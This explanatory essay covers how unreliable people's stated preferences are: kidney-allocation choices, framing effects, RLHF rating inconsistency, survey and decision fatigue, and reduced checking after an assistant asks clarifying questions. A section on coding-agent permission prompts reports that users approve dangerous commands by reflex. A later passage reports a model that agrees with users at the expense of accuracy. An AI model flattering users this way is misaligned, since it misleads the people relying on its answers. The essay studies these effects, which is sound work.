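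The number of features to compare doesn't explain it either. One easy pair differed on all five features, as the disputed pairs did, and people still chose the same patient 99% of the time.

The best explanation is that the changed answers were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula from the backflip experiment to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature, then added up a score for each patient. On the disputed pairs, people whose scores for the two patients were closer gave less consistent answers (a correlation of 0.43). A pair that is a close call for one person can therefore be easy for another.

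This test is slightly circular, because the weights came partly from the repeated answers. Someone who keeps changing their answer to the same pair will tend to get weights that make the two options look about equal. But Keswani and colleagues estimated the weights from the unrepeated choices alone and found the same pattern.

A changed answer to a close call isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who thinks two patients are equally deserving can pick A on Monday and B on Tuesday without changing their mind. Participants had to choose one patient, so they couldn't say that the two were equally deserving. Christiano and colleagues let people call a tie between two clips. A similar option here would have shown how much of the instability came from indifference, though it would not have settled who gets the kidney.

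### Two models of the same person

An elicitation system uses the answers to build a model of the person, so what matters in the end is whether the model changes too. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session's answers. They used *random forests*, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They then had pairs of models predict the choice for every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million of them in the second study, and counted how often the two models agreed:

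| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| One person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| One fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The fixed rule is a control. For example, the patient who has waited longer always gets the kidney, and the other features only break ties. Even models of this consistent rule agreed only about 89% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to learn it exactly. Too little data could therefore explain more than half of the 20-point disagreement between models of the same person.

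People agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than they agreed with strangers, which is a surprisingly small gap. It would probably be wider if the models compared had been trained on equal amounts of data. The models of different people were each trained on all of a person's sessions, while the models of the same person were each trained on a single session.

The difference between 80% and 89% does not establish Boerstler and colleagues' claim that people change how they decide from one session to the next, because the control rule never makes an error. A person whose priorities never change, but who wavers on close calls, would also produce models that agree less than 89% of the time. A fairer control would add some wavering to the rule.

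The 2025 study has better evidence of real change. Models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, and random wavering wouldn't cause that. The correlation was weak (−0.12), so the typical drift over two weeks was probably small.

Some people drifted much more than others. Keswani and colleagues split the 404 participants at the median on two measures, the stability of each person's answers and the stability of the models trained on them. On both measures, 147 people were in the more stable half (the stable group) and 153 were in the less stable half (the unstable group). In the unstable group, the importance of each feature kept shifting, and the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher than in the stable group. For three of the four sessions used for training, the unstable group's models also got worse over time.

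The stable people also changed, but in a more orderly way, relying more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. The choices alone don't show whether they were working out what they believed or getting tired and taking a shortcut. Their later answers deserve more weight in the first case and less in the second.

### The most informative questions are often close calls

Close calls are a particular problem for systems that choose their own questions. If a system's data already show that someone puts years of life far above working hours, it gains nothing by asking about a pair where that preference already predicts the answer. It instead asks about pairs near the point where the preference flips from one patient to the other, and those are the pairs on which people waver.

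The formula for information gain partly accounts for this, because it subtracts the uncertainty that comes from the person's own guessing. On the easy kidney pairs, nearly everyone chose the same patient, so an answer gives at most about 0.07 bits of information about the person. On the disputed pair in the table, the answer is almost impossible to predict, so it would give 1 bit if every answer could be trusted. Judging by how much stability varied among the participants, individual wavering removes about half of that, which still leaves much more than an easy pair gives.

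Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people to find out when choosing questions stops being worthwhile. (*Active learning* is their term for choosing each question based on the earlier answers.) Most of the simulated people scored each patient by a weighted sum of features. The researchers compared randomly chosen pairs with pairs chosen for information gain, using up to 50 questions:

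| What the simulated person did | Information gain compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Changed priorities, with five features to consider | Often better again within 10 to 20 questions |
| Changed priorities after 20 or 30 questions, with ten features | Often the same or worse |
| Used if-then rules where the system assumed weighted sums | Slightly better with many features, the same or worse with few |
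| Used features the system didn't know about | The advantage shrank as more features were missing |
| Kept the same weights but made errors, mostly on close calls | Better, even with a lot of noise |
| Used slightly different weights for every question | About the same at almost every noise level |

Late changes of mind do damage because an active questioner chooses its questions based on earlier answers. If those answers no longer hold, most of its questions have been about the wrong part of the problem. Random questions don't have this weakness. The researchers also tested a simpler method that always picks the pair closest to a tie under its current model. It recovered more slowly from changes of mind and lost its advantage over random questions when errors were frequent.

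The last two rows of the table matter most for the kidney choices. In both, a person sometimes gives different answers to the same question. Choosing questions carefully helps if the person's priorities are fixed and only the answers vary, but not if the priorities themselves change. The real participants probably varied in both ways, in proportions nobody has measured. The simulations are also simpler than people, and Keswani and colleagues say the next step is to compare the two methods on human participants.

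A designer who knows what kind of instability to expect can make the system ignore the first few answers, give recent answers more weight, or assume a broader range of ways in which people might decide. Broader assumptions make it harder to find good questions, though. It would also be sensible to repeat a few questions in every interview, since the system can't measure stability otherwise.

### The same choice in different words

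Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the layout but always described the patients in the same words. Their figures therefore don't measure how often people change their answers because the question is worded differently, which is one of the best-documented causes.

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programs described by the number of people saved:

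- 200 people will be saved (72% chose this).
- There is a 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved and a 2/3 chance that nobody will be (28%).

Another group of 155 got the same two programs, described by the number of deaths:

- 400 people will die (22%).
- There is a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that 600 will (78%).

Saving 200 of the 600 is the same as letting 400 die, yet the majority switched from the certain outcome to the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

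Random error can't produce this result, because it would pull both groups towards an even split without moving the majority to the other side. Nobody saw both versions, so we can't tell which people would have switched. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have switched.

A change in the form of the answer can have the same effect. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of bets such as these:

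- The safe bet: a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1.
- The long shot: a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

On average the two bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. Students rated the preferences they later reversed just as strong as the others, so they hadn't been indifferent. Lichtenstein and Slovic also calculated what random errors would produce, and no error rate fitted the results.

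Their explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it, usually by too little, which inflates the price of the long shot. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, and the odds matter more. When a second group named the most they would pay for each bet, instead of the least they would sell it for, their prices were lower and reversals were less common.

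The effect persisted under a much more careful procedure. Fourteen students played for real money, made every choice and set every price three times, and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. Six of them still reversed every time they had chosen a safe bet, and five did so sometimes. The experimenters then interviewed these 11 and pressed them to be consistent. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after hearing how someone could keep taking points from them by trading the bets back and forth. Two refused and insisted that both sets of answers reflected how they felt.

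In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times. He also priced the long shot higher all three times, at 500, 650 and 550 points, against 400 for the safe bet each time. His choices and the order of his prices were both stable, but they contradicted each other. A system that used only one format would have concluded that his preference was certain, however often it repeated the question.

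### Ratings, question order and the options on offer

The answers that companies use to train language models show similar problems. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in two public datasets. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training used for the robot's backflip.) In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The person had to give a number each time, though it is hard to have a real opinion about a greeting.

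In the other dataset, people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. When the researchers judged two requests to mean the same thing, the same person's ratings of them were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

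The inconsistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Leaving them out reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't random noise that averages out. Part of the gap in ratings may have a simpler explanation, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

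Some of the trouble comes from the rating scale, which the backflip experiment avoided by using comparisons. The answer options also matter. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" greatly changed the distribution of answers, because many people will pick an answer rather than appear ignorant. Without that option, a survey records opinions that some people don't have.

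Question order seems to matter less than these other effects, at least in simple questionnaires. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people rated the importance of various qualities of AI responses, presented in random order. An item's position shifted its rating by at most 1.4 points, with no significant effect overall. Order probably matters more when an early question changes what a later one means, as in the yarn shop interview that moved from "sell online" to delivery countries.

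The same paper compared people's stated priorities with the responses they rated highly. The two were almost unrelated when the researchers measured the responses' qualities through features of the text, but positively related when they used other participants' impressions of the responses. An apparent contradiction between what people say and what they choose can therefore come from how the qualities are measured.

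People also want different questions at different stages. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), 328 people read scripted conversations and picked the reply they would want from a recommendation assistant. They mostly preferred questions about features when the user's needs were vague, and leaned towards questions about particular items once the needs were clearer. The study didn't test which questions got stable answers.

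In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) tested whether the right material helps people who can't answer at all. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Anyone who was unsure could ask for examples or a technical explanation, and every participant did so at least once. People then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation.

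Saracay and colleagues say that these preferences were "unlocked". But they counted any non-empty answer as a preference and didn't ask the participants again a week later. Some participants may have discovered what they liked, while others may have just repeated something from the example.

### Whether to ask again

A person's answer might change because they report a fixed preference with some noise, or because they had no settled preference until they were asked and put one together from whatever the question brought to mind. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argued from reversals like those with the bets that people often construct their preferences in this second way.

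If a person's preference is fixed, repeating the question helps identify it. For someone who gives their true answer 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is right about 95% of the time, and the majority of five about 98%. The repeats should be days apart, because a person who remembers their first answer may just give it again. An interviewer can skip the repeats on easy questions, where people were already 99% stable.

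If the question constructs the preference, repeating it in the same form only makes the result look more certain, as it would have with the student and his bets. The interviewer should instead change the form, for example by asking the yarn shop's owner whether customers should be able to pay online, and later whether they should have to come in to pay. If she says yes to both, a third question won't reveal a hidden preference. The interviewer would do better to tell her that her answers conflict and show her what each site would be like for a customer.

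An experiment could distinguish these readings by varying the wording of the question. If people have a fixed preference and random noise, they should contradict themselves about as often when the wording changes as when it stays the same. If they contradict themselves more often when it changes, the wording is affecting their answers. The kidney studies used only one wording, so their data can't be used for this comparison. Their results fit a mostly fixed preference with noise on the close calls, but they would also fit people who built an answer each time from the same facts about the patients.

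Both readings are probably right, but about different questions. Nearly everyone has a firm view on the easy kidney pairs, but nobody has one on the merits of "Hi there". For cases in between, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest treating someone who picks A in 75% of contexts as having a weak but still usable preference for A. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) similarly suggests that a model of people's moral choices may need to match how often they choose each option, instead of predicting a single answer.

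People can also answer consistently across different wordings and still misunderstand the question. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test while answering a different question from the one the researchers meant. If the yarn shop's owner misunderstands "reserve", the builder will find out only by asking her what she thinks happens after a customer clicks the button.

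## Thirty choices in a row: what fatigue does to answers

The yarn shop owner would need about 26 answers if she gets 15% of them wrong. That number is right only if she is as accurate on the last question as on the first, and she might be tired by then. In 2015, four political scientists tested how much fatigue matters. They paid 4,921 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, $1.25 each to choose between two imaginary candidates for US president 30 times in a row.

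Market researchers have used this method, called *conjoint analysis*, since the 1970s. Each option is a profile with several features, such as a candidate's party, religion and favourite sport, and a computer sets every feature at random. Researchers estimate a feature's weight by comparing how often people choose profiles with and without it. If people choose 60% of the candidates from their own party and 40% of the others, party has an effect of 20 percentage points. Unlike in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, people don't have to say how important party is. But the result is an average over many people, and 30 choices give only a rough estimate for any one of them.

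Each person saw between 4 and 20 features per candidate, always including education and party. Someone who stops paying attention will choose less predictably, so careless answers should shrink the effects of both:

| | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 30th choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of education (percentage points) | 18.6 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| Effect of party (percentage points) | 26.3 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
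| Variation in choices that the two features explain | 10.4% | 7.9% | 7.5% |

Most of the decline came between the first choice and the second, which is too early for fatigue to be the cause. After that, little changed, and hardly anyone dropped out. A further survey of 1,613 people from another panel gave similar results.

If some share of answers became random, each effect would shrink by that share, and the explained variation by about twice as much. The fall from 7.9% to 7.5% is therefore roughly what would happen if 2% or 3% of answers had become random. For someone who starts with 15% errors, this would add about one percentage point over 28 questions.

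That is reassuring, but the participants were experienced survey takers judging a familiar subject. The researchers expect fatigue to set in sooner with subjects such as complex policy proposals. Thirty choices is also more than most studies use. *Stated Choice Methods in Long-Acting and Extended-Release HIV Technologies* reviews 44 studies with a fixed number of choices, and the median was 12.

### More features in each choice

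A question can also be tiring because it contains too much. *Beyond the breaking point?* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2021), a companion study by the same team, tested this. This is hard to test because an added feature can change what the others mean. If a profile leaves out a candidate's position on same-sex marriage, voters guess it from the candidate's party. Adding the position then reduces the effect of party, even when everyone is paying full attention.

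The researchers therefore looked for extra features that people couldn't guess from the main ones, such as the name of a candidate's famous relative. They had people make 15 choices between Senate candidates described by four main features and up to 35 extra ones. With no extra features, sharing the voter's party raised a candidate's chances by 19.8 percentage points, and the effect never fell below 14.7 as features were added. On the second panel, whose members take fewer surveys, the effect of sharing the voter's position on same-sex marriage fell from 19.0 points to 12.2 with 35 extra features.

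Extra features that people care about had a larger effect. In a test with hotel rooms, where the extra features included the material of the pillows, an ocean view was worth 17.5 points with no extra features, 14.1 with six and 8.2 with eighteen. The values of the other important features fell by similar proportions, so the order of importance stayed the same.

Some of that decline probably comes from real trade-offs rather than carelessness. A guest who reads everything and cares about pillows will sometimes give up the view for a better pillow, which lowers the measured effect of the view. Either way, the builder of the yarn shop's site needs about four times as many answers to measure an effect half as large with the same relative precision. Two front pages that differ in twenty ways therefore make a poor question, even if the owner answers it carefully.

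### Answers that are good enough

Survey researchers call it *satisficing* when people give an acceptable answer with little thought. People who satisfice may pick the first option, look at only one or two features, skip the instructions, or give the same answer to a whole block of questions. They also tend to answer faster.

Most of these signs can be innocent. People speed up once they know the layout, and ignoring a presidential candidate's favourite car is sensible. A habit of picking the first option is easier to detect, because the builder can swap the options. If the builder shuffles two front pages and the owner always taps the one on the left, she picks her real favourite only half the time, so her answers contain no information but don't favour either design. Without shuffling, the builder would conclude that she prefers whichever design it lists first.

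### Questions at the end of long questionnaires

Long questionnaires give much clearer evidence of fatigue. To measure it, researchers have to randomise where a question appears, because the questions at the end may be harder. Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) did this in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, using household surveys of about two and a half hours in rural Liberia and Malawi. They randomised the order of three blocks of questions, which shifted a given question by up to half an hour.

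From these shifts, they estimated the effect of an extra hour. When people had to list things themselves, such as gifts of money to others, they named 26% to 64% fewer. When the interviewer read out a fixed list, people were 10% to 19% more likely to report nothing for an item. Reported spending on food fell by 25%. The fixed list may have helped people remember, but the two formats covered different topics, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

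Most other randomised studies found similar results. In rural Ghana, *Are we done yet?* found that moving a household member one place down the list reduced the number of work activities reported for that person by 2.2%. The survey missed about one activity in twelve overall. *I Am So Tired! I Don't Know What to Do!* found that people scored 5% to 15% lower on financial literacy questions when the questions came at the end of a survey. This is useful evidence because those questions have right answers. Jeong and colleagues also cite an experiment with Kenyan farmers that found no effect.

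These results may be worse than those for the 30 choices partly because a "no" often lets people skip follow-up questions, whereas people's answers in the conjoint experiment couldn't shorten the series. But Jeong and colleagues found similar fatigue in phone surveys of 30 to 40 minutes, among people who had already completed several rounds. These people knew which answers led to more questions, so they would have said "no" from the start if they had only wanted to finish sooner. Mental effort therefore seems to contribute too.

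If an interview skips the refund questions after a "no" to online payment, the yarn shop owner has the same incentive to say "no". Late in the interview, a "no" that skips a whole topic is worth checking.

### Learning first, then tiring

People may also get better at answering as they go along. Economists study this by adding a scale, s, to the formula from the backflip experiment:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (R(A) − R(B))))

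When two options differ by 1, a person picks the better one 62% of the time if s is 0.5, 73% if s is 1, and 88% if s is 2. Learning raises s, and tiredness lowers it.

In 1994, Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly found that s fell significantly over a series of up to 16 choices, and later researchers often cited this as a reason to keep surveys short. Daly later helped retest the finding in *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012), which used several newer datasets from surveys that had shown each person up to 16 choices in random order. It found no general decline. The earlier studies it reviews had mixed results. In several experiments, answers improved over the first six to ten choices, and in some of these they then got worse. *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited* (Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene, 2014) also describes the evidence as mixed.

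An average that stays flat across a survey could hide some people who are learning and others who are tiring. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, looked for such groups in a survey about protecting rare fish in Lough Melvin, an Irish lake. Their model estimated how many people changed their priorities, or answered more or less predictably, between the early, middle and late choices. About two-thirds were stable throughout. Most of the others showed signs of learning at the start and of fatigue at the end. The researchers inferred learning and fatigue from the model and didn't ask participants whether they were tired, but the result would help explain why studies of averages disagree.

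According to *Discrete choice experiments*, a guide for communication researchers, answers may be noisier in the first few choices and again as the number of choices approaches 20 or more. The guide suggests starting with some practice questions, which take little time. But in the 30-choice experiment, the very first answers were the most predictable.

### Judges and nurses

*Decision fatigue* is the broader claim that making decisions wears people down and makes their later decisions worse. Its best-known evidence comes from a study of Israeli parole hearings. Friedman's *Study reveals fatigue linked to unfavorable court rulings* describes the study, which covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges over 50 days. Within each session, the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to almost zero, then returned to 65% after a food break. The usual interpretation is that tired judges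 fall back on the easy option of denying parole.

Critics objected that the order of cases wasn't random. The board tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. In the critics' data, those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. This probably explains part of the pattern. But even if every prisoner with a lawyer had come first, the order alone would only have lowered the success rate from 35% to 15%.

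Glöckner's *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016) offered another explanation. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will end the session with short cases, which are mostly refusals. In Glöckner's simulation, favourable rulings fell by a similar amount even though the judge never got tired. This doesn't prove that the real judges were unaffected by their breaks, as Mind Hacks' *rational judges not extraneous factors in decisions* (2016) points out, but it does mean that the famous graph isn't enough to show an effect.

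Medical studies have reported similar patterns, such as more antibiotic prescriptions later in the day. At one orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and 20% of the last. However, the order of appointments can depend on the patients' conditions, and researchers can usually find some trend over a day that looks like fatigue.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They used about 231,000 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where patients reached 174 nurses in an essentially random order and the nurse rated how urgently each caller needed care. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings, to be safe, and would more often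 choose their personal default, the rating they usually gave for that kind of complaint.

The best comparison came in the early afternoon, when two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while nurses on the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour and taken four. On a scale from 0 to 4, the morning nurses' urgency ratings were only 0.07 higher, and they chose their defaults about as often as the afternoon nurses did. Comparing calls before and after breaks showed no sign of fatigue either.

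Andersson and colleagues report that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect. That ratio overstates the evidence because their fatigue hypothesis allowed for effects larger than the whole rating scale. The range of plausible effects is more informative, and it rules out anything like the drop in the parole study, though a small increase in urgency ratings remains possible.

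The study also shows how easily a change in patients can be mistaken for fatigue. Different patients call at night, when local clinics are closed, and the share of calls with the highest urgency rose from 14.8% at around eight in the morning to 21.1% at around midnight.

Neither outcome measures mistakes directly. Tired nurses who rated some callers too high and others too low could have had the same average rating as fresh ones. The study is good evidence against a strong general drift towards safe or habitual choices, but it doesn't give the error rate that an elicitation system needs.

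### Approving almost everything

Many coding agents need permission before they run a command, so they ask their users for a great many yes-or-no answers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many people were approving by reflex.

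A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If nearly all the commands are safe, a careful user will also approve nearly all of them. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous and users catch only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If they caught every one, the approval rate would only fall from 97% to about 96%.

To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers review permission requests and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

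This fits the idea that approval becomes a habit, but tiredness can explain only a small part of the failure, since people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Anthropic doesn't report randomising when the command appeared, so the people who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic was announcing an automatic check to replace these requests, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

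Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or the plans may be wrong more often. Either way, one decision about a plan can provide as much information about what the user wants as five decisions about permission requests. By the entropy formula, an answer that is "yes" 97% of the time gives at most 0.19 bits of information, while one that is "yes" 61% of the time gives up to 0.96 bits.

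### When to stop asking

Errors reduce the value of an answer quickly. A yes-or-no answer is worth at most 0.71 bits at a 5% error rate and 0.19 bits at 25%. At the higher rate, narrowing 1,024 possible sites to one would take about 53 answers instead of 14. If the error rate rises during the interview, the builder should ask the next question only if

value of one bit × (1 − H(current error rate)) > cost of answering

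Suppose each question takes the yarn shop owner 10 seconds, and each bit of information saves her 30 seconds of corrections later. An answer is worth her time only if it gives more than a third of a bit, which requires an error rate below about 17.4%. If her error rate starts at 5% and rises by half a percentage point with each question, the builder should stop after 25 questions. If each bit saves her five minutes instead, the builder should ask about 69.

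The rule treats all bits as equally valuable. For a single decision between two options, the ask-or-act rule takes account of what a wrong guess would cost:

time saved = (chance that the current guess is wrong − error rate) × cost of a wrong guess

In the earlier payment example, the builder's guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a wrong guess takes 90 minutes to rework. Asking her instead saves 22.5 minutes on average if 5% of her answers are wrong, and 4.5 minutes if 25% are. At 30%, asking saves nothing because her answer is no more reliable than the guess. So the builder should ask about payment and other decisions that would take long to redo while she is fresh.

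The builder also has to adjust its answer model as she tires. Say she answers "reserve" early on, with a 5% error rate, and later contradicts that answer twice, each with a 25% error rate. If both designs were equally likely at the start and her errors are independent, there is still a 68% chance that she wants reservations. A builder that assumes 5% throughout would be 95% sure that she doesn't. The extra questions would then have taken up her time and made the result worse.

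Researchers routinely record one of the quantities in these rules, the time an answer takes, which is three to five seconds for a pair of robot clips. The rise in the error rate is known only roughly, and mostly as an average over many people. The 30-choice experiment implies a rise of about one percentage point, far less than in the example. At that rate, the owner's thirtieth answer would be nearly as useful as her second, and the builder would probably run out of good questions before the owner got too tired to answer them. The builder has to estimate the value of a bit and the harm from a wrong guess, because both depend on the task.

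The least certain quantity is how quickly a particular person tires, since Campbell and colleagues' results suggest that people differ a lot. To check for fatigue, the builder could repeat some early questions near the end, with the options swapped. If the person's error rate is still 5%, she will contradict an early answer about 10% of the time, and if it has risen to 25%, about 28% of the time. One contradiction is therefore weak evidence that she is tired, and a reliable check would take several repeats, making the interview longer.

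## People who are asked questions check the result less

Answering questions first can also lead people to check the finished work less. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a night in New York. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. They spent less time on the recommendations than the others did and accepted more of them unchanged, including more that broke a stated requirement.

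### An error beside the answer

Each participant worked through three of six scenarios. Every scenario had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with an open preference. In one scenario, participants had to get a smart lock installed within a week, but could either fit it themselves or pay someone to do it. For half of the participants, the assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts, then gave a recommendation with one paragraph on each part. The other half got a recommendation straight away, based on randomly chosen preferences.

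The researchers had prepared four versions of every paragraph, so that either preference could appear with the requirement met or broken. Everyone saw one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. For a participant who wanted to fit the lock themselves, the faulty paragraph still recommended doing so, but with a mounting bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. The faulty recommendations therefore followed people's answers as closely as the correct one did. The requirements stayed on screen, so anyone could find the error by comparing them with the recommendation.

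For people who had answered questions, one error was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other in the part it hadn't. For the yarn shop, the first error might be a reservation page that holds a skein for one day when the owner had said a week. Each of the 18 possible errors appeared equally often in both positions, so any difference can't be due to some errors being easier to spot.

The errors were easy to miss. In a pilot with 21 people, six found the broken requirement. Only one person found a factual error that contradicted a source, so the main experiment used only broken requirements.

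### More acceptance of right and wrong answers

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Recommendations accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct recommendations accepted | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted | 39% | 52% |
| Requests for a change based on preference | 19% | 11% |
| Average satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

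All of these differences were statistically significant, though mostly not by a wide margin, so a repeat of the experiment could find smaller effects. The review times don't include time spent answering questions. The people who answered questions had already thought about two of the three topics, which may have helped them read faster.

The extra errors that people let through after answering questions were mostly in the topics the assistant had asked about. When the error was in one of those topics, they accepted the recommendation 60% of the time and named the error 23% of the time. When the error was elsewhere, they accepted it 43% of the time and named the error 37% of the time, which is close to the 39% and 38% for people who got no questions.

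Several other differences were not significant. Overall, people named the error in 30% of faulty recommendations when they had been asked questions and 38% when they had not. When the researchers explained the errors at the end, people said they had noticed 40% of them with questions and 50% without. Both differences suggest weaker checking, but the experiment may have been too small to confirm it. The two groups opened the sources about equally often and had similar general trust in the assistant.

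The questions raised acceptance of correct recommendations by 15 percentage points and of faulty ones by 13. People therefore became more willing to accept both, without becoming noticeably worse at telling them apart. This mostly saves time when the assistant is nearly always right. In the experiment, however, two thirds of the recommendations were faulty, so nearly two thirds of the additional acceptances were of faulty ones.

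Part of the increase is a real benefit, because without questions the assistant had to guess people's preferences, and people more often asked for something else. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that people with health questions also valued an assistant that asked for context first, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

People who were asked questions may have accepted some of the extra faulty recommendations because they matched their preferences better. For faulty recommendations, preference requests fell from 18% to about 11%, nearly as large a drop as in requests that named the error. Some people who weren't asked questions may have sent a faulty recommendation back only because they disliked the lock.

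### Feeling understood, or getting what they chose

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations for the reduced checking. One is that the exchange makes people feel understood. In conversation, people ask and answer questions to establish that they understand each other well enough to continue. After such an exchange, a participant may feel that installation is settled, although the assistant asked only who would do it, not when. People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood their requirements and preferences better (5.4 against 4.9 out of 7). They also felt less need to double-check its recommendations (5.1 against 5.7).

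The other explanation is that people relax when they see their own choice in the text. If you said you wanted to fit the lock yourself and a paragraph recommends doing so, it looks like a careful response to your needs, so you may skim the rest.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every paragraph on a topic the assistant had asked about followed the participant's choice, and every other paragraph followed a random one. Another experiment could give the assistant people's preferences from an earlier survey and have it ask nothing. If people still missed more errors in the paragraphs that matched their preferences, the personalised text would be enough to explain the effect. A second group could answer questions and then get recommendations that ignored their answers, which would test the effect of answering questions without personalisation.

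Older research on human teams found that people were more confident in a decision when the leader had considered their input (cited in Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*).

Their own experiments show that the kind of input matters. People who corrected the boxes a system had drawn around objects in photographs trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. There was no such effect when people adjusted a list of the words that best indicated a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. Correcting a box draws attention to a mistake, which a question about who should install a lock doesn't do.

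### Satisfaction and acceptance don't measure fidelity

User satisfaction and acceptance rates can rise because the result is closer to what the person wants or because the person is checking it less. A developer who compared Zheng and colleagues' two assistants on either measure would choose the one that asked questions. That assistant probably did match people's preferences better, but its users also accepted more results that broke their requirements, and neither measure would have shown this. To measure fidelity, the developer also has to compare the result with the person's requirements, or plant errors and count how many of them people accept.

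Ratings can mislead even when nobody asks clarifying questions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model several sets of instructions. In a test that repeatedly pushed it towards wrong answers, the model was accurate 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree with the user. The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policy with one version, and another 198 each use one for feedback on emails they had written. People found the most accurate version the least satisfying, and the quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

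Reduced checking belongs in the ask-or-act rule as a cost of asking, and these results give a rough idea of its size. Suppose one finished yarn shop site in ten breaks a requirement, and an error that the owner misses costs 90 minutes to fix later. If questions raise the chance that she accepts a faulty site from 39% to 52%, the added cost is

0.10 × (0.52 − 0.39) × 90 ≈ 1.2 minutes

Asking her about payment then loses her about 3.2 minutes instead of 2, still far less than the 13.5 minutes it saves. For a question that saves only seconds, such as one about the format of the opening hours, reduced checking is another reason not to ask.

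The size of the effect outside the experiment is uncertain. The participants sent a prewritten request, always got exactly two questions, and read prepared recommendations of about 200 words. The researchers supplied the requirements, and none of the participants would have to use the lock. A shop owner who wants a website would probably remember her own requirements better and care more about them, but a whole website takes much longer to check than a 200-word recommendation.

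### Experience doesn't reliably restore checking

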